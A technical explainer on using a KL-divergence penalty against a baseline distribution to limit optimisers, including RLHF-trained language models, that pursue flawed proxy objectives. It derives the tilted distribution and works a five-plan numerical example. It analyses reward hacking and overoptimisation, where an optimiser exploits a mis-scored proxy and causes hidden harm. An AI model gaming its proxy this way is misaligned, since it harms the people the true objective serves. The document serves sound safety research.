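# Limiting an Optimiser with a KL Penalty Against a Baseline Distribution

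## Why an optimiser is held near a baseline

A KL penalty against a baseline distribution limits how far an optimiser goes in pursuit of an objective that may be wrong. An optimiser is any procedure that searches a set of possible actions or plans for the one with the best score, such as a route planner or the process that trains a language model on human ratings. The baseline distribution, p0, gives every action the probability it has in typical behaviour. The optimiser can depart from p0, but a penalty is subtracted from its score according to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure from information theory of how much two distributions differ. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) described every leading language model of that time as trained this way, with a model that only predicts text as the baseline.

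### The incomplete objective

An optimiser needs a limit because its designers can rarely write down everything they care about. Instead, it works on a proxy cost C, a measured quantity that it is told to minimise. Any loss that C leaves out is a hidden harm. *New paper*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of work by Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a program told to make money on the stock market, with no term in its objective for whether it causes a crash.

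A gap like that matters more as the optimiser gets better. Human traders have much the same gap in their pay formula, but they rarely crash the market because they choose among ordinary trades. A program that ranks every possible sequence of trades takes the one with the highest score, which may be very good or just very badly mis-scored. A wider search takes in more badly mis-scored sequences, and if even one of them scores higher than the best correctly scored sequence, the program will choose a mis-scored one every time.

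In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes that a person values, where physical limits force trade-offs among them and a robot improves a score that depends on only some of them. They prove that every attribute omitted from the score ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the score, and so increase its score, which means it had not yet reached a final state.

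How bad that is depends on how low the omitted attribute's minimum is and whether gains in other attributes can make up for it. The main theorem's exact condition is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set, so no attribute can increase without limit while the person stays equally well off. Where this holds, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, full optimisation of any incomplete score pushes the person's utility below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers value ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but include only the first two in the score. True utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly, and it ends below its starting point whichever two attributes the score contains. The theorem covers only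 full optimisation, so a small amount may still help, as it does at first in the recommender example.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies this to optimisers. Optimising a proxy also improves the true objective at first, but makes it worse once the correlation between them breaks down. This second phase is usually called overoptimisation.

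Following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, two of which are directly relevant to a penalty. In the regressional kind, the proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal, as height is to basketball ability, and the result is disappointing but not disastrous. In the extremal kind, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but diverges sharply outside it, often without warning. The damage then depends on how large the rare errors get. According to an analysis that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises, strong optimisation goes from useless to harmful as the gap between proxy and goal becomes more heavy-tailed, meaning more prone to extreme values.

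People have taken typical actions many times, and the results have been tolerable. A designer who cannot list the hidden harms may therefore still know that their average under typical behaviour is bearable. This knowledge covers only the average, not each action, and it no longer holds if circumstances change. A pure maximiser does not use it.

### The penalty

The remedy is to put the baseline into the objective. Instead of a single action, the optimiser picks a probability distribution p over actions, and it picks the p that minimises

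E_p[C] + λ KL(p‖p0).

Here E_p[C] is the average proxy cost when p generates the actions, and λ is the penalty weight, the amount each unit of divergence adds to the objective. At λ = 0 the objective is the proxy cost alone. As λ grows, the best p approaches p0. For values in between, the best p is a tilted distribution, which is p0 reweighted towards actions with lower proxy cost. Machine learning reverses the signs. The objective in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is to maximise expected reward minus β times the same divergence, so reward is −C and β is λ.

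The divergence is an average of logarithms,

KL(p‖p0) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/p0(x)],

with the sum running over all actions x. For continuous quantities an integral replaces the sum, as in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback Leibler information* entry, which lists the 1951 paper by Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler that gave the measure its name. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, the factor by which the optimiser makes an action more or less likely than the baseline does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Cohen and colleagues offer a helpful way to read the number. Imagine an observer who watches the actions and wonders whether p or p0 is producing them. If p is the true source, the divergence is the amount of evidence for p that the observer can expect to gain.

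The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the distributions can change its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) places it in a family of divergences indexed by a number called the order. KL has order 1, and only the divergence of order 1/2 is symmetric.

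The KL penalty was first used for purposes other than safety. In statistical physics, C is an energy, λ is a temperature, and the quantity to minimise is a free energy. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) derives the same expression from an economic problem, in which a decision-maker with limited resources for deliberation weighs the utility of a better policy against the information needed to move away from a default one. The paper then recovers several standard rules of control theory from this expression, including risk-averse and worst-case control. In machine learning, *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) presents the penalty as a common way to stabilise training by keeping updates to the model from growing too large. None of these accounts involves hidden harm. Treating p0 as a record of what is tolerable,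 and λ as a safety setting, is one interpretation of the formula among several, and it is reliable only to the extent that p0 is an accurate record.

### Why the optimiser's distribution comes first

Since the order matters, it needs a reason. Take a choice between an ordinary action and a strange one. The baseline picks the strange action with probability 0.1, the optimiser with probability 0.5. With the optimiser first,

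KL(p‖p0) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

With the baseline first,

KL(p0‖p) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

That is not much of a difference. But let the strange action become rarer under the baseline while the optimiser goes on picking it half the time:

| Baseline probability of the strange action | KL(p‖p0) | KL(p0‖p) |
|---|---|---|
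| 0.1 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.01 | 1.614 | 0.637 |
| 0.0001 | 3.912 | 0.692 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.693 |

As the action becomes rarer under the baseline, KL(p‖p0) grows without limit, and it is infinite if the baseline never takes the action, because the formula then divides by zero. KL(p0‖p) levels off at ln 2, because it is an average weighted by the baseline's probabilities and gives no weight to an action the baseline never takes.

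Suppose the ordinary action has proxy cost 10, the excluded action has proxy cost 0, and λ = 1. Under KL(p‖p0), the optimiser never takes the excluded action, and the same holds for any λ above zero. Under the reversed penalty, if q is the probability of the ordinary action, the objective is 10q − ln q. This is smallest at q = 0.1, so the optimiser takes the excluded action nine times in ten. Cohen and colleagues argue that KL(p‖p0) is preferable for safety because a bad outcome that is impossible under the baseline stays impossible under any policy at a finite divergence from it.

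The reversed order also does worse with actions that the baseline allows. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the best policy under each order and shows that optimising a reward under the reversed penalty is equivalent to optimising a transformed reward under KL(p‖p0). The transformation is increasing and convex, so it keeps the ranking of actions but stretches the gaps at the top. Putting the baseline first therefore has the same effect as exaggerating the proxy's highest scores, which are the ones a designer has most reason to distrust.

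Machine-learning researchers call KL(p‖p0) the reverse KL and KL(p0‖p) the forward KL, and they often choose between them for reasons unrelated to harm. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), for example, the reverse KL gave better results for training a small language model on mathematics, probably because the forward KL kept the model's output more random than the task required.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that KL(p‖p0) penalises a model only where the model places probability, so an optimiser may abandon most of what the baseline does and settle on one action that the baseline makes likely. This is usually tolerable for a safety limit, because repeating one action is still typical of the baseline, but it is a problem where the baseline's variety was worth keeping.

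A second weakness, harder to dismiss, is that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees that two points near a third are near each other. An optimiser can therefore stay close to an imitation of a person without staying close to the person. Cohen and colleagues prove this in two lines. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but the baseline, an imperfect imitation of that person, takes it with a tiny probability. An optimiser that copies the baseline exactly has zero divergence from the baseline and infinite divergence from the person.

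### Five plans

A choice among five plans is enough to show the problem and the remedy with numbers.

| Plan | Baseline probability | Proxy cost | Hidden harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 0.15 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 0.049 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 0.001 | 0 | 1,000 |

The baseline's expected proxy cost is 5 + 2.4 + 0.9 + 0.196 + 0 = 8.496, and its expected harm is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so typical behaviour is wasteful but bearable. A pure minimiser always picks E, which saves 8.496 in proxy cost but causes 1,000 in harm. Someone who could see the last column would pick D, at a total cost of 4.

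Checking the proxy against typical behaviour would probably not expose the flaw. The proxy cost equals the full cost on plans A to D, and 100 draws from the baseline have about a 90% chance of never including plan E.

Not every limit on departures from the baseline would help. Suppose the designer let the optimiser move at most 0.1 of probability from some plans to others (a cap on the total variation distance). The optimiser would take 0.1 from A, the most expensive plan, and give all of it to E, raising expected harm from 1 to 101. Cohen and colleagues prove that under any such cap, only the actions the proxy ranks best gain probability, even when the baseline is perfectly trustworthy.

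A KL penalty is larger for plans that are rarer under the baseline. By a formula in van Erven and Harremoës, an optimiser that always chooses the same plan has a divergence of −ln p0 for that plan, which is 0.69 nats for A, 3.02 for D and 6.91 for E. At λ = 2, always choosing E scores 0 + 2 × 6.91 = 13.8, which is worse than the 8.496 for keeping the baseline. Always choosing any one of the other four plans is also worse than the baseline, and the closest is C, with 6 + 2 × 1.90 = 9.8. At this λ, only a mixture of plans can improve on the baseline.

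## Solving the penalised problem

One formula gives the best mixture of the five plans, and the best distribution in any problem of this kind. The distribution that minimises E_p[C] + λ KL(p‖p0) is

p*(x) = p0(x) exp(−C(x)/λ) / Z.

To use it, take the baseline probability p0(x) of each action and multiply it by exp(−C(x)/λ). This factor is 1 at zero proxy cost, and it shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.72) each time the cost rises by λ. The products do not usually add up to 1, so divide each by their total,

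Z = Σ p0(x) exp(−C(x)/λ),

which is also the average of the factor under the baseline. The result, p*, is the tilted distribution.

### Derivation with a Lagrange multiplier

For a finite set of actions, calculus gives the formula in a few lines. The probabilities have to sum to 1. The method of Lagrange multipliers deals with this constraint by adding ν(Σ p(x) − 1) to the objective, where ν is a number to find later, and then letting each p(x) vary freely. Setting the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero gives

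C(x) + λ log[p(x)/p0(x)] + λ + ν = 0.

The last two terms are the same for every action, so C(x) + λ log[p(x)/p0(x)] must equal a constant, F. Solving for p(x) gives p(x) = p0(x) exp(−C(x)/λ) exp(F/λ). These probabilities sum to 1 only if exp(F/λ) = 1/Z, which means F = −λ log Z. This solution is a minimum because the expected cost is linear in p and the KL divergence is strictly convex.

The term λ log[p(x)/p0(x)] penalises any action that the optimiser takes more often than the baseline does, and rewards any action it takes less often. The optimiser raises the probability of a better action until the penalty cancels the action's advantage. All actions then have the same value once the penalty is included, so moving a little probability from one to another gains nothing.

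The same property is useful in simulation. *Adaptive importance sampling with forward-backward stochastic differential equations* (2018) is about estimating an average like Z from random draws. If the draws come from p* and each is corrected for the change of distribution, every draw gives exactly Z.

### Derivation without calculus

The second proof compares an arbitrary distribution p with p*. Putting the formula for p* into the definition of the divergence gives

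KL(p‖p*) = KL(p‖p0) + E_p[C]/λ + log Z.

Multiplying by λ and rearranging gives

E_p[C] + λ KL(p‖p0) = −λ log Z + λ KL(p‖p*).

The left side is the objective. On the right, p appears only in the last term, which is never negative and is zero only when p = p*. So p* is the unique minimiser, and the minimum is −λ log Z. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof with reward in place of cost. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) used the same identity with a uniform baseline.

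Unlike the first proof, this one works unchanged for infinitely many actions and shows that any other p is worse than the optimum p* by exactly λ KL(p‖p*).

The minimum value, −λ log Z, is the free energy. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, trace the name to the Helmholtz free energy of thermodynamics, which is energy minus temperature times entropy and measures how much work a system can deliver at constant temperature and volume. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, interpret the free energy as a certainty equivalent, the fixed amount worth as much to a decision-maker as facing the choice. In cost form, it lies between the lowest available proxy cost, which it approaches as λ falls to zero, and the baseline's expected proxy cost, which it approaches as λ grows.

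### The five plans at λ = 2

| Plan | p0 | C | exp(−C/2) | p0 × exp(−C/2) | p* | Density ratio p*/p0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 10 | 0.00674 | 0.00337 | 0.141 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.30 | 8 | 0.01832 | 0.00549 | 0.229 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.15 | 6 | 0.04979 | 0.00747 | 0.312 | 2.08 |
| D | 0.049 | 4 | 0.13534 | 0.00663 | 0.277 | 5.65 |
| E | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0.00100 | 0.042 | 41.7 |

The five products add up to Z = 0.02396, and dividing each product by Z gives p*. For plan A, p* is 0.00337/0.02396 = 0.141.

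The expected proxy cost weights each cost by its new probability:

1.406 + 1.834 + 1.870 + 1.107 + 0 = 6.22.

The divergence weights the logarithm of each density ratio in the same way:

−0.178 − 0.062 + 0.228 + 0.479 + 0.156 = 0.62 nats.

The objective is therefore 6.22 + 2 × 0.62 = 7.46, which agrees with −2 log 0.02396. The baseline scores 8.496, so the mixture is better by about 1.03. The surcharge rule also holds for plan A, where 10 + 2 log 0.281 = 7.46, and for plan E, where 0 + 2 log 41.7 = 7.46.

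The optimiser now chooses Plan E, which has a hidden harm of 1,000, about one time in 24, up from one in a thousand. Expected harm rises from 1 to about 42, while proxy cost falls by 2.28. The optimiser has solved the problem exactly, but the result is still bad because λ = 2 is too low for this table.

### Consequences of the formula

Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another removes Z:

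p*(x)/p*(y) = [p0(x)/p0(y)] × exp(−[C(x) − C(y)]/λ).

So the odds between two actions depend only on their baseline odds and the gap in proxy cost. In the example, plan B's proxy cost is 2 lower than plan A's, a gap equal to λ, so the odds of B against A rise by a factor of e, from 0.6 to 1.63.

Two actions with equal proxy cost keep their baseline odds relative to each other, even if one does harm that the proxy misses. Suppose two trades earn the same profit, one of them is harmful, and ordinary traders choose the harmless one 99 times as often. The penalised optimiser may make both trades more common, but it will still choose the harmless one 99 times as often. A pure minimiser need not keep that ratio. This protection holds only when the profits are equal. If the harmful trade earns slightly more, the ratio shifts in its favour by a factor that depends on λ.

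Actions that are impossible under the baseline stay impossible, since p0(x) = 0 makes p*(x) = 0. Any action with a positive baseline probability and a finite proxy cost keeps some probability at every λ above zero, so a designer who wants to forbid it has to remove it from the baseline or give it an infinite proxy cost.

Across the five plans, p* moves from the baseline towards the pure minimiser as λ falls. Plan E's probability rises from 0.0015 at λ = 20 to 0.983 at λ = 0.5. If several actions tie for the lowest cost, p* approaches the baseline restricted to those actions, which keeps their odds relative to one another unchanged.

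Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the collapse at λ = 0 would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model that maximised the reward would produce only the best-scoring text. For a model meant to generate varied text, the penalty therefore helps preserve that variety, in addition to limiting hidden harm.

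So far the optimiser could choose any distribution, but a real optimiser chooses from a restricted family, such as the distributions that a particular neural network can represent. The identity still holds, and since −λ log Z is fixed, the best member of the family is the one with the smallest KL(p‖p*). Dymetman describes finding this member as projecting the family onto p*.

An optimiser that must commit to a single plan x has divergence −log p*(x) from p*, so its best choice is C, the most probable plan under p*. Committing adds a penalty of 2 × (−log 0.312) = 2.33, and 7.46 + 2.33 gives the 9.8 found earlier for always choosing C. Keeping the baseline would be better, but this optimiser cannot do so because the baseline spreads probability over more than one plan. Restricting the optimiser in this way can also break the properties above. For example, it now always chooses plan C, which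 was half as common as plan B under the baseline.

### When a solution exists

The formula works only if Z is finite and above zero. Z is above zero if the baseline sometimes takes an action with finite cost. It is finite whenever the proxy cost has a lower bound or, equivalently, as Dymetman notes, whenever the reward has an upper bound. For example, if the cost is never negative, no factor exceeds 1, so Z is at most 1. A designer can always make Z finite by capping the reward.

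Trouble starts when scores can be arbitrarily good. Suppose the reward under the baseline follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that a reward near r has density exp(−r). Then

Z = ∫ exp(−r) exp(r/λ) dr,

with the integral running from zero upwards. For λ above 1 this is λ/(λ − 1). At λ = 1 or below it is infinite, and the penalised problem has no solution, because the optimiser can always find a distribution with a lower objective. Under a heavy-tailed reward Z is infinite at every λ, with consequences for safety that belong with the analysis of harm.

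When costs have no lower bound and Z is finite, −λ log Z is still the greatest lower bound on the objective, but p* might not reach it. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) rules this out by adding a condition that amounts to p* having a finite expected cost.

### Accept or reject

Many objectives only sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable. A checker marks a mathematical answer right or wrong, or a filter looks for a forbidden word. Give accepted actions a proxy cost of 0 and rejected ones a cost of 1, and let a be the probability that the baseline's action passes. Then Z = a + (1 − a) exp(−1/λ), and the optimiser's action passes with probability

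μ = a / [a + (1 − a) exp(−1/λ)].

If the baseline passes one time in ten, the results are:

| λ | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|
| no penalised optimisation (baseline) | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 |

As λ falls to zero, each rejected action's probability goes to zero and each accepted action's probability goes to p0(x)/a. This limit is the baseline conditioned on acceptance, or the filtered baseline. Drawing actions from the baseline until one is accepted gives a sample from it. Dymetman gives an example with five outputs that have baseline probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. If only the first three are acceptable, they have half the total probability, so filtering doubles their probabilities to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

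Without a penalty, the filter is no better than any other distribution over accepted actions. All of them have an expected proxy cost of zero, including one that always repeats a single action. Dymetman proves that the filter has the smallest divergence from the baseline among these distributions. Its divergence is −log a, or 2.3 nats when the baseline passes one time in ten. So in this case even a vanishing penalty keeps the optimiser's divergence from the baseline finite, and a hidden harm becomes at most 1/a times as likely as under the baseline.

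The order of the two distributions also matters here. As λ falls to zero, KL(filter‖p*) goes to zero, but KL(p*‖filter) is infinite at every λ above zero, because p* always leaves some probability on rejected actions and the filter leaves none. A designer therefore cannot replace p* with the filter as the target for a language model that gives every text some probability. Every such model would have infinite KL divergence from the target, so the divergence could not be used to rank them.

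A restricted family of distributions may not contain the filter, and a small λ can then favour a poor substitute. Dymetman compares two candidates for the five outputs. One is accepted 93% of the time and closely resembles the filter. The other is accepted 98% of the time but puts 0.88 of its probability on one output. On these numbers, the second has the better objective when λ is below about 0.064, because its 5-point gain in acceptance outweighs its larger divergence from the baseline. The same mechanism is relevant to how trained language models depart from the filter.

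### Origins and interpretations

The formula is older than its use in machine learning. Its general form is known as the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula, after Donsker and Varadhan (1975), in *Asymptotic evaluation of certain Markov process expectations for large time. I. II*, a study of random processes over long periods. For any bounded function f,

log E_p0[exp(f)] = max over p of { E_p[f] − KL(p‖p0) }.

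Setting f = −C/λ and multiplying by −λ turns this into the statement that the free energy is the minimum of the penalised objective.

With f = C/λ instead, the maximising p is the distribution an imagined opponent would choose to shift probability towards high costs, subject to a penalty for departing from p0. *InFlow* (2026), a paper on seasonal energy storage, uses the formula both ways, to choose the controls and to allow for errors in the assumed behaviour of the system.

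The lecture notes *IID Large Deviations* also give the formula in reverse, with KL(p‖p0) as the largest value of E_p[f] − log E_p0[exp(f)] over all bounded f. A limit on the divergence therefore restricts the average of every bounded f under p, including quantities that the proxy does not measure, which is the basis for bounds on hidden harm.

*I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszár, 1975) treats the problem geometrically. Given a convex set of distributions, the I-projection of p0 is the member of the set with the smallest KL divergence from p0. If the set consists of all distributions with a given expected cost, and the I-projection exists and has a positive density, then it is p0 times an exponential of the cost, which is the tilted distribution again. Csiszár proves this without Lagrange multipliers, whereas Gottwald and Braun start from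 the same constraint and use a multiplier, which equals 1/λ.

KL divergence behaves here like a squared distance and obeys a version of Pythagoras's theorem. If p has the same expected cost as p*, then

KL(p‖p0) = KL(p‖p*) + KL(p*‖p0).

In the five-plan example, a mixture of 11% plan B and 89% plan C has an expected proxy cost of 6.22, the same as p*. Its divergence from the baseline is 1.48 nats, the sum of its divergence from p* (0.86 nats) and the divergence of p* from the baseline (0.62 nats). The objective therefore ranks the mixture below p*, even though the mixture never uses plan E and causes no hidden harm, while p* causes a hidden harm of about 42. Among distributions with the same expected proxy cost, the penalty selects the one closest to the baseline, which is not always the safest.

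Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the baseline as the prior, exp(−C/λ) as the evidence, and p* as the posterior. If all costs are zero or more, we can sample from p* by drawing actions from the baseline and keeping each with probability exp(−C(x)/λ). Z is the fraction kept. With the five plans at λ = 2, this procedure keeps every draw of plan E, about one in 148 draws of plan A, and 2.4% of draws overall. The accept-or-reject filter is the extreme case, in which the probability of keeping an action is either 1 or 0.

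In these terms, λ sets how strongly the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update as modest when the penalty is strong. In this view, training is approximate inference, a search for the model closest to the posterior, p*. Training minimises the divergence from p*, which *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) distinguishes from the penalty term, the divergence from p0.

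Korbak and colleagues argue that this Bayesian reading is better than the usual one, which treats the penalty as an addition to reward maximisation. They point out that language models degenerate when trained to maximise reward without a divergence term, while methods that minimise a divergence without maximising reward work well. The two readings of the penalised objective are mathematically equivalent by the identity, so the dispute is about which is more useful. The Bayesian reading separates two failures that need different repairs. The target p* may be wrong, or the trained model may be far from p*.

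The "evidence" here concerns the proxy score, not the true objective. The posterior describes typical behaviour given a good proxy score, so if most of the typical ways to get a very good score are harmful, most of the behaviour it describes will be harmful too. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as the strength of the penalty.

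## Setting the strength: proxy cost against effort

The tilted distribution leaves one number for the designer to choose, the penalty weight λ. Each λ gives one distribution, and so one expected proxy cost and one divergence from the baseline. Together these pairs form a frontier: no distribution with the same divergence has a lower expected proxy cost. Some points on the frontier for the five plans are:

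| λ | Expected proxy cost | Divergence (nats) | Chance of plan E | Expected hidden harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no optimisation (baseline) | 8.50 | 0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 5 | 7.74 | 0.08 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 2 | 6.22 | 0.62 | 4.2% | 42 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 3.17 | 42% | 418 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 6.75 | 98% | 983 |

Moving from λ = 5 to λ = 2 lowers the proxy cost by 1.52 and adds 0.54 nats, a reduction of 2.8 per nat. Moving on to λ = 1 lowers it by another 3.35 and adds 2.55 nats, or 1.3 per nat. Each rate lies between the values of λ at the two ends of the step, and as the step shrinks, the rate approaches λ. So λ is an exchange rate, in units of proxy cost per nat. The optimiser stops where a small further increase in divergence would lower the proxy cost only as much as it raises the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes the penalty weight as a price on movement away from the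 reference distribution.

As optimisation continues, each additional nat lowers the proxy cost by less and adds more hidden harm. The hidden harm per nat is about 67 on the step from λ = 5 to λ = 2 and about 148 on the next step.

### Deriving the slope

The algebra is easier with t = 1/λ, which is zero at the baseline and grows as the penalty weakens. A small increase in t changes each probability p\*(x) at the rate p\*(x)(E[C] − C(x)), where E[C] is the current expected cost. Actions cheaper than average gain probability and dearer ones lose it. Multiplying by C(x) and adding up over all actions gives

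dE[C]/dt = E[C]² − E[C²] = −Var(C).

As 1/λ increases, the expected cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost under p\*. If every action the optimiser still uses has the same cost, this variance is zero and lowering λ further does not reduce the expected cost.

The divergence is −t E[C] − log Z. The derivative of log Z is −E[C], a standard result that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses in its reward form. Two terms then cancel, which leaves

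dKL/dt = t Var(C).

Dividing the derivative of the expected cost by the derivative of the KL divergence gives the slope of the frontier, which is −1/t, or −λ. At λ = 2, the variance of the five plans' cost is 5.73. Raising 1/λ from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the expected cost by about 0.057 and adds about 0.029 nats of KL divergence, a ratio of about two to one, which matches λ.

The divergence of p\* from the baseline is also the derivative, with respect to λ, of the free energy −λ log Z, which *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) writes in reward form as a function of the penalty weight alone. A designer can therefore estimate the divergence from estimates of Z at two nearby values of λ.

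Equal steps in λ can have very unequal effects because the variance changes with λ. For the five plans, the variance is 3.2 at the baseline. It rises to 7.0 at λ = 1, where the optimiser splits its choices between plan E and the rest, and falls to 0.3 at λ = 0.5, where the optimiser almost always chooses E.

The same calculation works for a quantity the proxy does not measure. If H is the hidden harm, its average changes with t at the rate −Cov(H, C), so average harm rises when more harmful actions tend to have lower proxy costs. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives an exact version for tilts of any size, where the change in average true reward equals the covariance between the true reward and the density ratio under the baseline.

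In the five-plan example, the covariance at the baseline is −8.5 and the variance is 3.2, so even the first small reduction in proxy cost adds 2.65 times as much hidden harm. The sum of proxy cost and harm is 9.5 at the baseline and 12.8 at λ = 5, and no λ brings it below 9.5. A designer who sees only the proxy cannot work out this covariance. The frontier shows how much each λ reduces proxy cost, but not whether that reduction outweighs any added harm.

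### The Gaussian rule

The frontier has a simple formula if the proxy cost follows a normal distribution under the baseline, with standard deviation σ. Tilting a normal distribution moves its mean and leaves its variance unchanged. The expected cost therefore falls by σ²/λ, and the divergence is σ²/(2λ²). Eliminating λ gives

gain = σ√(2 KL).

An improvement of one standard deviation takes 0.5 nats of divergence, two take 2 nats, and three take 4.5 nats. The same rule gives λ = σ/√(2K) for a designer who wants a divergence of K nats.

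The rule is approximately right for weak tilts, even when the costs are not normal. *Steered Not Stirred* shows that the divergence between two weak tilts of the same baseline is about half the squared tilt times the variance of the difference between their rewards. If one reward is constant, this reduces to the formula above.

The five plans have a baseline standard deviation of 1.79. At the divergence reached with each λ, the Gaussian rule predicts a gain of 0.71 against a true gain of 0.76 for λ = 5, 2.00 against 2.28 for λ = 2, and 4.51 against 5.63 for λ = 1. The gap grows because of plan E, whose cost is 4.7 standard deviations below the mean. A normal distribution would put about one action in a million that far out, but E has a baseline probability of one in a thousand. An optimiser that beats the Gaussian rule by a wide margin has found an unusually thick tail of good scores, and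 someone should inspect the actions in that tail.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves an upper bound of the same form as the rule. It applies when the reward is sub-Gaussian under the baseline, which means its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. No distribution at a given divergence can then gain more than σ√(2 KL), whatever algorithm produces it. This σ can be larger than the reward's actual standard deviation, which is why the five plans can exceed the rule without contradicting the theorem. For somewhat heavier tails, Mroueh adds a term proportional to the divergence, so the bound rises faster. Earlier experiments on language models had found proxy gains that grew roughly with the square root of the divergence.

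### A price or a budget

A designer can also set a KL budget, a hard upper limit K on the divergence, and minimise expected proxy cost within it. This gives the same solutions as a price. Suppose that p\* at some λ has a divergence of exactly K. Since p\* minimises the penalised objective, any other distribution p satisfies

E_p[C] + λ KL(p‖p0) ≥ E_p\*[C] + λK.

Any p within the budget has a penalty of at most λK, so its expected cost cannot be lower than that of p\*. The divergence grows continuously as λ falls, so every binding budget corresponds to some λ.

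A divergence budget stops constraining the optimiser once it is large enough to allow the pure minimiser. For the five plans this happens at 6.91 nats, the divergence of always choosing E. This is a case of complementary slackness, the general principle that either the optimiser uses the whole budget or the weight on divergence has fallen to its lower bound. *ARES* (2025), a method for training models that reason about text and images, relies on this principle.

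The budget in Mroueh's formulation limits the average divergence over all prompts, so a single λ applies to every prompt. The prompts on which scores vary most tend to use the largest share of the budget. The divergence on a few prompts can therefore be large even when the average is small.

A fixed λ and a fixed KL budget are equivalent only while the proxy stays the same. Suppose an error gives plan E a proxy cost of −20 instead of 0. At λ = 2, its probability rises from 4.2% to 99.9%. A budget of 0.62 nats, which gave the same result as λ = 2 before the error, limits plan E to about 15% however low its proxy cost is, because a higher probability would exceed the budget.

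A budget has the opposite weakness when the proxy barely distinguishes the plans. If all the proxy costs are divided by 100, the optimiser at λ = 2 stays almost exactly at the baseline. Under the budget, it still uses all 0.62 nats and picks plan E 4.2% of the time, which lowers the proxy cost by only 0.02. If the worry is a wildly wrong score, a budget is the better limit, and a minimum λ alongside it stops the optimiser from using the budget for trivial gains.

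### What the effort is supposed to be

Calling the divergence "effort" suggests that it measures something real, and several fields have proposed what that might be. Ortega and Braun treat it as the cost of processing information. They consider a decision-maker who narrows a set of possibilities B down to the part of it that is also in A, and they make three assumptions about the cost:

- It depends only on the conditional probability of A given B.
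- Narrowing in two stages costs the same in total as narrowing all at once.
- Narrowing to a less probable set costs more.

When a restriction is made in stages, the probabilities of the stages multiply and their penalties add. Only multiples of the logarithm have this property, so the penalty must be −λ log P(A|B), where λ sets the units. Restricting the baseline to a set of actions with total probability a therefore carries a penalty of −λ log a, which equals λ times the KL divergence of the restricted baseline from the original. The KL penalty extends this from ruling actions out to making them more or less likely.

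The physical version of the argument uses a box containing a single molecule of gas at constant temperature T. Compressing the gas with a piston to a fraction p of its original volume takes kT ln(1/p) of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the volume settles one bit, namely which half the molecule is in, and takes about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Ortega and Braun point out that setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions also settles one bit but takes far more energy. The logarithm applies to all of these devices, but the conversion factor from bits to energy varies between them, so no universal value of λ can be derived from physics.

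Ortega and Braun's account also addresses an old puzzle about satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. If a person with limited time has to work out the best way to use it, that problem is harder than the original one. Ortega and Braun answer that the decision-maker doesn't need to reason about the limit. In their example, someone draws numbered balls from an urn, remembers the highest number so far, and stops when resources run out. Only an outside observer describes the resulting choices as a distribution that trades value against effort. With numbers from 1 to 10 and 0.02 deducted per draw, stopping after about 35 draws is best.

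The distribution of the best of many draws provably approaches a tilted distribution in which 1/λ corresponds to the number of draws. This result is weaker than it sounds, because with enough draws, or a low enough λ, both distributions put nearly all their probability on the best option anyway. With only a few draws, they can differ noticeably.

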